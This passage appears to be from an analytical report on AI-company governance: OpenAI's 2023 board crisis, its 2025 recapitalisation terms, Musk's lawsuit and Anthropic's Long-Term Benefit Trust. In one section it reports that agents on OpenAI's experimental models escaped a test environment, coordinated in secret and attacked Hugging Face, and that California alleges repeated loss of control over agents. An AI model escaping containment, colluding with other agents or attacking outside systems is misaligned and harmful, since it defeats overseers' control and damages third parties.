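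On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Neither Shear nor his predecessor, Murati, gave the board much support. Murati worked for Altman's return while she held the job, and Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

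On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join a new research team there, and it was willing to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it and apologised for his part in the dismissal. The three independent directors were still a majority of the four remaining directors, and neither investors nor staff had the right to vote them out.

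The directors gave in on Tuesday night. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a new board with Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only previous director to stay. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and agreed to an internal investigation. He rejoined the board less than four months later.

### What overrode the vote

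The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make employees stay under a successor. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who quits alone ordinarily loses colleagues, computers and access to the models. If nearly all the employees had left together for Microsoft, they would have kept their colleagues, and Microsoft already ran the data centres OpenAI depended on and held a licence to its technology. Nadella testified that if OpenAI had imploded, Microsoft would still have had a stake in the AI it was developing.

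The board could limit that licence by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI, but the companies reportedly agreed in 2023 on a profit test for such a declaration, which OpenAI could not yet meet.

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. She said it made the employees' threat to leave more believable and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. The offer also changed what would happen if employees carried out the threat. Suppose the directors scored outcomes by how well they served the mission, giving OpenAI 100 under a new chief executive and 70 under Altman. If the staff scattered to many employers, research would slow, and the directors might score that at 60. If the staff moved to Microsoft together, they would build the same technology without a charity in control, and the directors might score that at only 20.

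Let q be the chance that the staff leave if the directors refuse to reinstate Altman. If the staff would scatter, refusing is worth 100 − 40q, which is better than reinstating him as long as q is below 75%. If they would go to Microsoft, refusing is worth 100 − 80q, which is better only if q is below 37.5%. The numbers are invented, but Microsoft's offer made a mass departure both more likely and worse for the mission. Toner could therefore have been right that the mission might survive OpenAI's destruction and still have had good reason to give in on Tuesday.

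Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). Divided equally among 770 people, that would be about $38 million each. Microsoft had its own investment to protect, since it could eventually receive at least $92 billion under its profit cap.

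It is unclear from the letter how many people signed for money, out of loyalty to Altman, or because they expected the company to collapse. Toner later said many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Sutskever, who held $4 billion in shares, testified that he was not worried about losing them. He called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary" to save the company from the instability the dismissal had caused.

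The directors made their position worse by explaining so little. Nadella could not get clear answers from them and suspected jealousy or a misunderstanding. The directors had a 52-page memo from Sutskever about Altman's conduct but did not give it to the staff. Most or perhaps all of its screenshots came from Murati, who was by then trying to bring Altman back. Sutskever, at least, was unprepared for a revolt because he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

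Microsoft then helped choose the directors' replacements. Nadella testified that he vetoed some candidates and approved others, and that he mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". He denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. Taylor correctly told the court that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one. But by then this legal power gave the directors little control, and they used it to hand over their seats on terms that other people had negotiated.

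### What later evidence added

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reported that the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined 30,000 documents. They found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, but that Altman's conduct did not require it. According to OpenAI's summary, they also found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached these conclusions. The lawyers also worked for directors who had joined the board as part of the deal to bring Altman back, although Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

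Toner gave a more detailed account in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said that he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that two executives had told the board of "psychological abuse".

Sutskever testified under oath in the Musk litigation that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In a memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He also wrote that Altman had created an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence".

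One section of the memo dealt with the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Sutskever claimed that Altman had lied to Murati about what the executive Jason Kwon thought of a review involving GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning, Sutskever said he had relied on Murati and never asked Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one. Murati's own testimony strengthens the accusation. She said Altman had wrongly told her a model had clearance to skip the safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026). She also described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

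The testimony also exposed a poor process. Sutskever called it "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. In the memo he had suggested people for the directors to interview, but he did not know whether they had interviewed any. According to Lopatto, the directors gave neither Altman nor Brockman a chance to respond and did not consult Microsoft or any other investor.

The four directors who removed Altman had some reason for secrecy. Sutskever used an email that would disappear after reading, and he kept the memo from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". Altman and Brockman held the other two of the board's six votes, so if one of the four had changed sides, the board would have split 3–3 and Altman would have kept his job.

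### Whether the crisis tested nonprofit control

*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, attributes Altman's return to a powerful investor that was also a supplier and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace, and treats it as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its early commitments. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, call the episode a "management coup". On this view, nonprofit control failed. The directors had clear legal authority and used it for a routine purpose, replacing a chief executive they did not trust. If they could not do that, they would probably have struggled with anything more expensive, such as keeping a profitable model off the market or closing projects to help a competitor.

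The crisis may also have been a badly handled dispute about candour that never tested the board on safety. The directors did not tell employees that any model was dangerous. They published one sentence about Altman's communications and asked employees to risk their jobs and savings on that basis. Some of the 745 signatories might have refused to sign if the board had shown them evidence of a specific hazard, particularly those who had joined OpenAI because they worried about AGI.

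This defence of the device separates candour from safety more sharply than the evidence supports. Outside directors learn about a company's risks largely from its executives. If a chief executive misinforms them about safety reviews, they cannot tell whether there is a hazard to act on. Toner's account and Murati's testimony suggest that such misinformation was part of the dispute, though no published evidence indicates that the directors dismissed Altman to prevent an immediate danger.

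Better preparation might well have changed the result. The directors could have recruited a successor in advance, had a lawyer check Sutskever's claims and given the staff some of the evidence on the first day. But most of the pressure on them came from circumstances that would also exist in a dispute about a dangerous model. Employees would still own shares, and Microsoft would still have the computers, the licence and a reason to hire them. The pressure might even be greater, because withholding a valuable model would cost everyone money, while replacing Altman did not have to. The engineers who built the model might also sincerely disagree with part-time directors about the danger.

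The case for failure therefore better explains who held power at OpenAI, although it can't settle how the staff would have responded to a proven hazard. Parr proposes giving a nonprofit a separate board, with influence over the business but not control. The nonprofit would avoid confrontations it is likely to lose, but it would also give up its power to stop the company. Anthropic's trustees, who elect directors but do not run the business, would still depend on a board that can keep its staff. To prevail in 2023, OpenAI's directors would have needed control of something the employees could not take with them or find elsewhere, but OpenAI had already licensed its technology to the company that was offering the employees jobs.

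## How OpenAI's nonprofit control was renegotiated, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, a year after the directors failed to replace Altman, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire its own staff "to pursue charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science" and have only the powers of a minority shareholder. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the announcement, noted that OpenAI had not committed the new corporation to the nonprofit's mission.

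OpenAI's stated reason was that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors supplying that much wanted conventional shares. This explains why OpenAI would change what investors received, but it is a weaker reason for ending the nonprofit's control, because people often buy shares in companies whose boards they cannot choose. Meta's shareholders, for example, accept that Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. OpenAI itself later raised $50 billion from Amazon even though the nonprofit still appoints its directors.

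### The campaign against the plan

The attorneys general were already involved when OpenAI made its announcement. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, and her department described OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal, and coordinated with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

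On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Not For Private Gain published its open letter later that month, with former OpenAI employees among the signatories. The campaign's main legal concern was state oversight, because the states' authority over a charity extends to any business it controls. If the nonprofit gave up control, the states would lose nearly all their authority over OpenAI's operations, and only shareholders could sue if the company ignored its public benefit purpose. Giving the nonprofit more money would not have restored that authority.

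OpenAI reversed course on 5 May, announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware department attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI did not concede the critics' case, telling Bonta ten days later in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the April petition "advances serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

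OpenAI may also have wanted to protect itself from a takeover. The Financial Times had reported in February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unsolicited bid from Elon Musk. Not For Private Gain pointed out that if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal mainly to the company, such rights would mostly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

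Some opponents also rejected the revised plan. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, regardless of the nonprofit's formal control.

### Who appoints and removes the directors

California agreed not to object to OpenAI's recapitalisation in return for conditions set out in an agreement with the company, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October 2025. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection the next day on very similar conditions.

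The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N shares in the business, OpenAI Group PBC. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. Under the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

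That vote would be hard to win against the Foundation's wishes. If each ordinary share carries one vote, shareholders other than the Foundation held 74% of the votes at closing, and about nine-tenths of those votes would have been needed to remove a director. Microsoft, with about 27%, could have blocked a removal by voting with the Foundation. The Foundation would also choose the replacements. Still, directors who expect to make unpopular decisions know that investors have a way to remove them.

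The company also needs the Foundation's approval for any sale of the company or its material assets, any change to its stated public benefit, and any amendment that would disproportionately harm the Foundation's Class N rights. The Foundation keeps these approval rights only while it holds the Class N shares, which its board can decide to give up.

A larger weakness is that the two boards had almost the same members. At closing, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the chair of its safety committee, was also a director of OpenAI Group. The Foundation could dismiss the company's directors, but the people deciding whether to do so would mostly have been those same directors. The states required that within a year at least one more person serve only on the Foundation's board. They also required annual training to remind directors who serve on both boards that their duties are to the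 mission. OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer provides that training, with outside lawyers.

OpenAI Group must have a majority of independent directors, who cannot be employees or managers. Its own board decides whether a director's other relationships could compromise their judgement. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that OpenAI already counted some directors as independent despite possible conflicts of interest.

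### What directors may consider on safety

On "safety and security issues", OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. OpenAI had to put this rule in its certificate of incorporation, so it can't drop the rule merely by changing a policy.

For example, suppose delaying a model for three months would cost the company $5 billion and reduce the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh those two effects against each other. OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to count the $5 billion as a loss to stockholders. They could still justify releasing the model on time by arguing that the revenue would pay for safety research, or that a less careful competitor would otherwise win the customers, because both arguments concern the mission.

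The rule also depends on what counts as a safety issue. The signed terms count every decision of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee as one, but do not otherwise define the phrase. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly cover other matters where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

### The power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, so in their committee work its members owe their duty only to the mission. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The Foundation and the company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Kolter may attend all OpenAI Group board meetings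 but is not a member of that board.

The states mostly preserved powers the committee already had, as Kolter said in an interview that Fortune (2025) published a few days later. Altman had left the committee in 2024, and its other three members, including the retired general Paul Nakasone, also sat on the company's board. The committee takes its authority from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024 and has not published. The board can change that authority if it tells California in advance.

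### What the states can do

The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. California cannot veto the proposal, but three weeks gives its lawyers time to ask a court to intervene.

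OpenAI also promised to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet California's lawyers twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears any dispute. The agreement is far more enforceable than the promises in OpenAI's Charter, because a named public official can sue over specific terms.

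The Charter gained less than the critics' summary suggests. The Delaware department lists the use of the Charter's principles among the commitments Jennings secured, and one of her lawyers called the Charter a key concession. The agreement with California says only that OpenAI Group "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use" to carry out the mission. The Charter is not on the list of documents that need the Foundation's approval to amend, or on the list of changes that require 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain accepts that the promise to stop competing and assist a rival would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which does not include it.

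### Safeguards before and after

Not For Private Gain compared the structure OpenAI had from 2019, its December 2024 plan and the final result. The table follows that comparison, with the last column adjusted to the signed terms:

| Safeguard | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit control of the business | Yes, including management | No | Appoints and can remove directors; approves some major changes |
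| Nonprofit power over releases | Yes, through general control | No | Yes, through the safety committee |
| State oversight of the business | Yes, through the nonprofit | No | Over the Foundation's use of its powers, and the promises to the states |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Yes, but the company's board judges who is independent |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from its powers over safety and directors |
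| Promise to stop and assist | In the Charter | Not mentioned | OpenAI Group publishes the Charter, but its certificate does not include the promise |

The attorneys general preserved much of what the December plan would have removed. But the nonprofit lost the general control of the business it had under the earlier structure and kept a narrower power over safety. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", but the Foundation now has no separate right to govern them.

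Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote that the recapitalisation preserved "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" and said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values.

Weissman's statement is too strong as a description of the law, since the Foundation can appoint the company's whole board and stop a product. It more fairly describes what the public had seen by October 2025, because the nonprofit's directors had tried to impose their judgement once, in 2023, and lost. Taylor's claim is mainly about formal powers, and few large AI developers had a comparable structure. Neither statement shows whether directors who serve on both boards would use the Foundation's powers against the company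 they also run.

### Musk v. OpenAI

While the states negotiated, Elon Musk was suing in federal court in California to enforce OpenAI's original purpose. He had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), or about $44 million, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. He filed the case in August 2024, after founding a competing developer, xAI.

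Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. When a charity accepts money for a stated purpose, the law can treat it as holding the money in trust for that purpose. Musk argued that his gifts were for a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, and that Altman and Brockman had used them to build a business that enriched themselves and investors. His second claim was unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had profited unfairly at his expense. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust.

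Musk asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and to direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, Fortune (2026) reported. He also wanted Altman removed from the board. The damages would go to a charity because he alleged a wrong to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

Ordinarily, someone who makes an outright gift to a charity cannot sue over how the charity later uses it. The attorney general brings such suits on the public's behalf, partly to protect charities from lawsuits by disappointed donors. A donor has a better case if the gift came with enforceable conditions. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had none. They also said that OpenAI had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had sued because he could not have sole control.

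Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss Musk's case in January 2026 and sent it to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). California's earlier agreement with OpenAI did not rule out such claims, because it does not decide anyone's rights in other litigation.

The trial began on 27 April 2026, as Scripps News reported, and lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. They did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. According to Michigan Public (2026), she said that "a substantial amount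 of evidence" supported the finding.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The appeals court appears not to have ruled by early December. No court has decided whether OpenAI's founders breached a charitable trust.

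The time limit matters more for promises like OpenAI's than Musk implied. OpenAI changed in stages over several years, first adding a capped-profit company, then licensing its technology and later removing the cap. A donor who sues early may have trouble proving harm, but one who waits until the result is obvious may miss the deadline. California's attorney general is in a stronger position because state law allows the office ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets.

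### How the Foundation has used its powers

Kolter's testimony at the trial was the first public evidence that the safety committee had delayed any models. In November 2025 he had declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or modified a release, citing the confidentiality of its work. Under oath he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's questions had caused a delay on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony in a review of the agreements' first ten months, and reports his statement that nobody at the company had pushed back.

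Kolter's testimony is evidence that the committee has some influence. But he described requests for delay, which the company evidently agreed to, so the committee's power to compel the company remains untested. The published testimony leaves out which models were delayed and for how long, and the committee may have made one or both requests before the recapitalisation.

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed development of a model called Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyberattack capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI attributed the slowdown to its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The article does not mention the committee, so the decision is evidence that OpenAI can accept a costly delay, but not that the Foundation imposed one.

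The committee's hardest case came a few weeks earlier, during testing rather than a release. In July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Staff had noticed agents communicating as early as May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

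A power to halt releases does little to prevent harm that a model causes before release. The committee's approval right is broader on paper. It covers the company's actions on safety and security, and the committee's authority includes reviewing how OpenAI develops models. That authority would seem to cover running powerful agents without the monitoring OpenAI had said was important. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

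Part-time directors need staff to supervise a company of this size. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them do this, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also still had no chief executive. The 2025 terms give its board an unusually strong remedy if the committee lacks staff. OpenAI Group must supply the employees, technology and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is needed if the two disagree.

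In September, Kolter was still the only director who served on the OpenAI Foundation's board alone. Two recent additions, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers. The Foundation has since made one appointment that strengthens the safety committee. Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, joined the committee and attends OpenAI Group's board only as a non-voting observer.

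Christiano's appointment meets the requirement for a second separate director. If nobody has left the committee, two of its five members now have no seat on the company's board. That gives it more independence and technical knowledge than in October 2025, but directors who serve on both boards still have a majority.

### California's lawsuit

California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. He accused them of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of obstructing his investigation (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

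The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it later admitted that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

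Bonta is suing under California's law against unfair business practices and its law on public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers the community. The state could use both laws against a developer with no nonprofit. Although the Foundation is a defendant, the case does not appear to rest on the 2025 agreement or on Bonta's authority over charities.

That choice is practical because, to prove that directors broke the mission-only rule, California would need evidence of what they knew and which interests they considered. A nuisance claim depends more on what the company did and the danger it created. If OpenAI has withheld internal records, as Bonta alleges, the nuisance claim is easier to bring.

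Nobody has yet asked a court to enforce the 2025 agreement, but California still could. Bonta reserved all his rights when his office signed it, and he filed the new case in the same San Francisco court that would hear a dispute over its terms. If the records show that directors allowed the tests to continue for commercial reasons, California could bring a further claim under the agreement.

### What a stock market listing would change

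OpenAI was reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's power to appoint directors or the mission-only rule. OpenAI would not have to give California 21 days' notice of a listing unless it changed the Foundation's rights as part of it. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

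Selling new shares would dilute the Foundation's vote. If its stake fell to 15%, removing a director over its objection would require the votes of about 78% of the other shares, down from 90% at closing. The Foundation could still appoint the replacement.

A listing would also let many more shareholders sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders suing to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit and public benefit must together own at least 2% of its shares. At the $852 billion valuation that Scripps News gave in May 2026, that is about $17 billion of stock. For a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. Investors who care about the mission could then afford a large enough stake to sue, but so could investors who think the directors have given up too much profit.

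The directors would also see from the share price how much caution was costing the Foundation. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, so a 5% fall in the share price after the committee delayed a model would reduce its assets by about $10 billion on paper. Not For Private Gain had already warned that the Foundation's right to extra shares if the price rises tenfold might bias the committee towards speed. Committee members are not allowed to weigh stockholders' gains, but the Foundation is a stockholder, and its directors could argue that its losses leave less money for the mission.

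## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works and how it was filled

In 2023 Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five outsiders with no financial stake in the company, and gave it the right to elect some of the company's directors and eventually most of them. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, owns a large part of the company it supervises.

Anthropic had planned a body similar to the trust from the start. Its 2021 investment documents provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee, which was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, the company asked law professors and outside lawyers to look for weaknesses in the plan, and replaced the committee with the trust.

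### Why Anthropic wanted trustees

Anthropic justified the trust by pointing to externalities, the harms and benefits of a transaction for people who are not party to it. A customer can refuse to pay for a bad product, but a member of the public cannot bargain with an AI company over the risk of a catastrophe. An ordinary company's directors are under pressure to put stockholders' financial interests first, because stockholders can elect, remove and sue them, and because the company often pays them in shares.

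Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors were already allowed to weigh the public interest against profit. But that permission was of limited use while investors could vote out a director for relying on it. Under the trust, most directors would eventually be chosen by people who wanted them to consider the public.

Anthropic expected the trustees to make sure, for example, that the company's leaders had an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against foreign governments, even if this meant not being first to market. It did not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

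### What the trustees can do

The trust's power comes from Class T, a special class of shares that Anthropic created when it closed a funding round in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains that these shares have almost no economic value. The shares let the trustees elect and remove certain directors and entitle them to advance notice of some major actions. Those actions include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the company's certificate of incorporation.

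Under the 2023 design, the trustees' right to notice does not let them veto a decision. If Anthropic's managers planned to release a model that the trustees considered too dangerous, the trustees could ask for the test results and advise the board to wait, but they could not forbid the release. If the directors they had elected did nothing, the trustees could replace them, and once the trustees controlled a majority of seats, the new directors could delay the model or dismiss the chief executive. This process is slow, while a company can release a model in an afternoon. The power to replace directors probably works better as a deterrent, because directors know who can remove them.

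The trustees can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and its purpose matches the company's, so the trustees cannot consider only safety. They must see that Anthropic balances its stockholders' interests with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. If they fail in that duty, the trust agreement allows the company to take action against them. It gives the same right to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but not to anyone who represents the public.

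Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Each term lasts one year, so trustees can reassess their colleagues often, and one who falls out with the others may not be reappointed.

### When the trust could elect a majority

At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, rising to two and then three. The last increase would come on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. Anthropic argued that a young company works best when few people have to agree, and that a gradual start would let it correct mistakes in an untested structure.

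This trigger is much better than the one in OpenAI's Charter, because a date is unambiguous and investments are fairly easy to add up. The board had to determine that enough money had been invested, so it could have delayed the trigger, but only until the fixed date in 2027.

The funding condition was met before the time limit. According to a 2024 news report, quoted by Stein-Perlman (2024) in a discussion of his post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the trust could elect one director at the time, and would be able to elect two from July and three from November. Counting back eight months from November puts the board's finding in about March 2024, when Amazon added $2.75 billion to its investment. The trust therefore gained the right to elect a majority of the board two and a half years before the latest possible date.

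### The stockholders' override

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend it to others. The designers wanted to be able to fix the trust without making it easy to dismantle when the stakes were high, so they allowed the trustees and the stockholders to amend it together. The trustees and the board could also amend it, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, because after that the trustees would have been agreeing on changes with directors they had chosen.

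A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe that protects stockholders against the trustees. There is a reasonable case for one, because trustees who pick their own successors might become incompetent or pursue their own aims, and nobody else could vote them out. The required supermajority would rise over time, as the company gained experience with the trust and developed more powerful technology.

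Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentages in these accounts. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts the threshold at 75% of the voting power before November 2025 and 85% from then on. Longterm Wiki is a reference site that uses a language model to check its entries against documents. The calculation left out Class T shares and non-voting preferred stock. The 75% vote was one of two routes, and the other depended on majorities of the founders' and preferred investors' stock.

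If those figures are right, anyone with slightly more than 25% of the counted votes could at first block a change by the supermajority route, and later slightly more than 15% was enough. Because non-voting stock is excluded, a supermajority can also represent a much smaller share of the company than its percentage suggests. If 40% of all Anthropic's stock had no vote, for example, an 85% supermajority of the rest would represent only 51% of the company. The exclusion would leave out some of the largest investors but give the founders and early backers more weight.

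The override therefore protected the trustees fairly well from outside investors as long as the founders supported the trust. It protected them much less if the founders and the voting investors agreed that the trustees were a nuisance. That could easily happen in the dispute where the trust matters most, when the trustees want to stop something that both management and investors want to do.

### The argument that the trust was powerless

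Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that the public had no good reason to believe the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A supermajority of stockholders could overrule it, and Anthropic had not disclosed how large that supermajority had to be. If a few investors held most of the votes, a supermajority might be easy to assemble. Even without a vote, trustees might avoid provoking investors for fear of losing their powers. He also thought the secrecy was a bad sign, because publishing the percentage would do Anthropic little harm unless the number was embarrassing.

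Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, answered part of this argument in the press. He said that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so they could not elect directors and would not count towards a supermajority. The same was true of holders of Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought. Stein-Perlman asked in response who did own the voting shares and how that might change. He was more satisfied by the news that the trust would gain its majority in November, and said he no longer needed to see the milestones.

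In hindsight, Anthropic's secrecy looks like weaker evidence that it was hiding embarrassing terms. A threshold of 75%, rising to 85%, is demanding, so Anthropic would have had little reason to hide it. It would more plausibly have wanted to keep quiet about the alternative route through the founders and preferred investors. But private companies rarely publish their agreements with investors, so Anthropic may have had no particular motive for secrecy.

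The complaint that outsiders could not check the arrangement was sound, and remained so for two more years. loops read the certificate that Anthropic had amended in September 2026 and found no procedure for overriding the trust. The nearest provision, for converting the Class T shares into ordinary ones, required the trust's consent. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. This is hard to reconcile with Longterm Wiki's figures, which come from an earlier certificate. Anthropic may have moved the threshold, or the earlier certificate may have set a percentage for a procedure described elsewhere.

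loops also noticed that the trust seemed to be a party to a separate voting agreement, again unpublished, which might restrict whom it could elect. On 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic filed for its stock market listing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Anthropic made override terms public only as part of the listing.

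Other participants in the 2024 discussion doubted that the documents mattered much. One argued that Amazon and Google would not have invested billions in a company whose trustees could halt its work for months, so the two companies must have had some way to prevent it. Another replied that the investors might have thought a long pause unlikely. The reply is more convincing, because investors often accept some chance of losing everything, as OpenAI's early backers did.

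Another suggestion was that the trust exists to free Anthropic's leaders from stockholders, not to restrain them. The objection in the discussion was that a public benefit corporation's directors already have that freedom. They do in court, but stockholders can still vote them out. The trust can both restrain executives and protect them from impatient investors, and outsiders will have trouble telling which it is doing until the trustees and executives disagree.

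### The trustees since 2023

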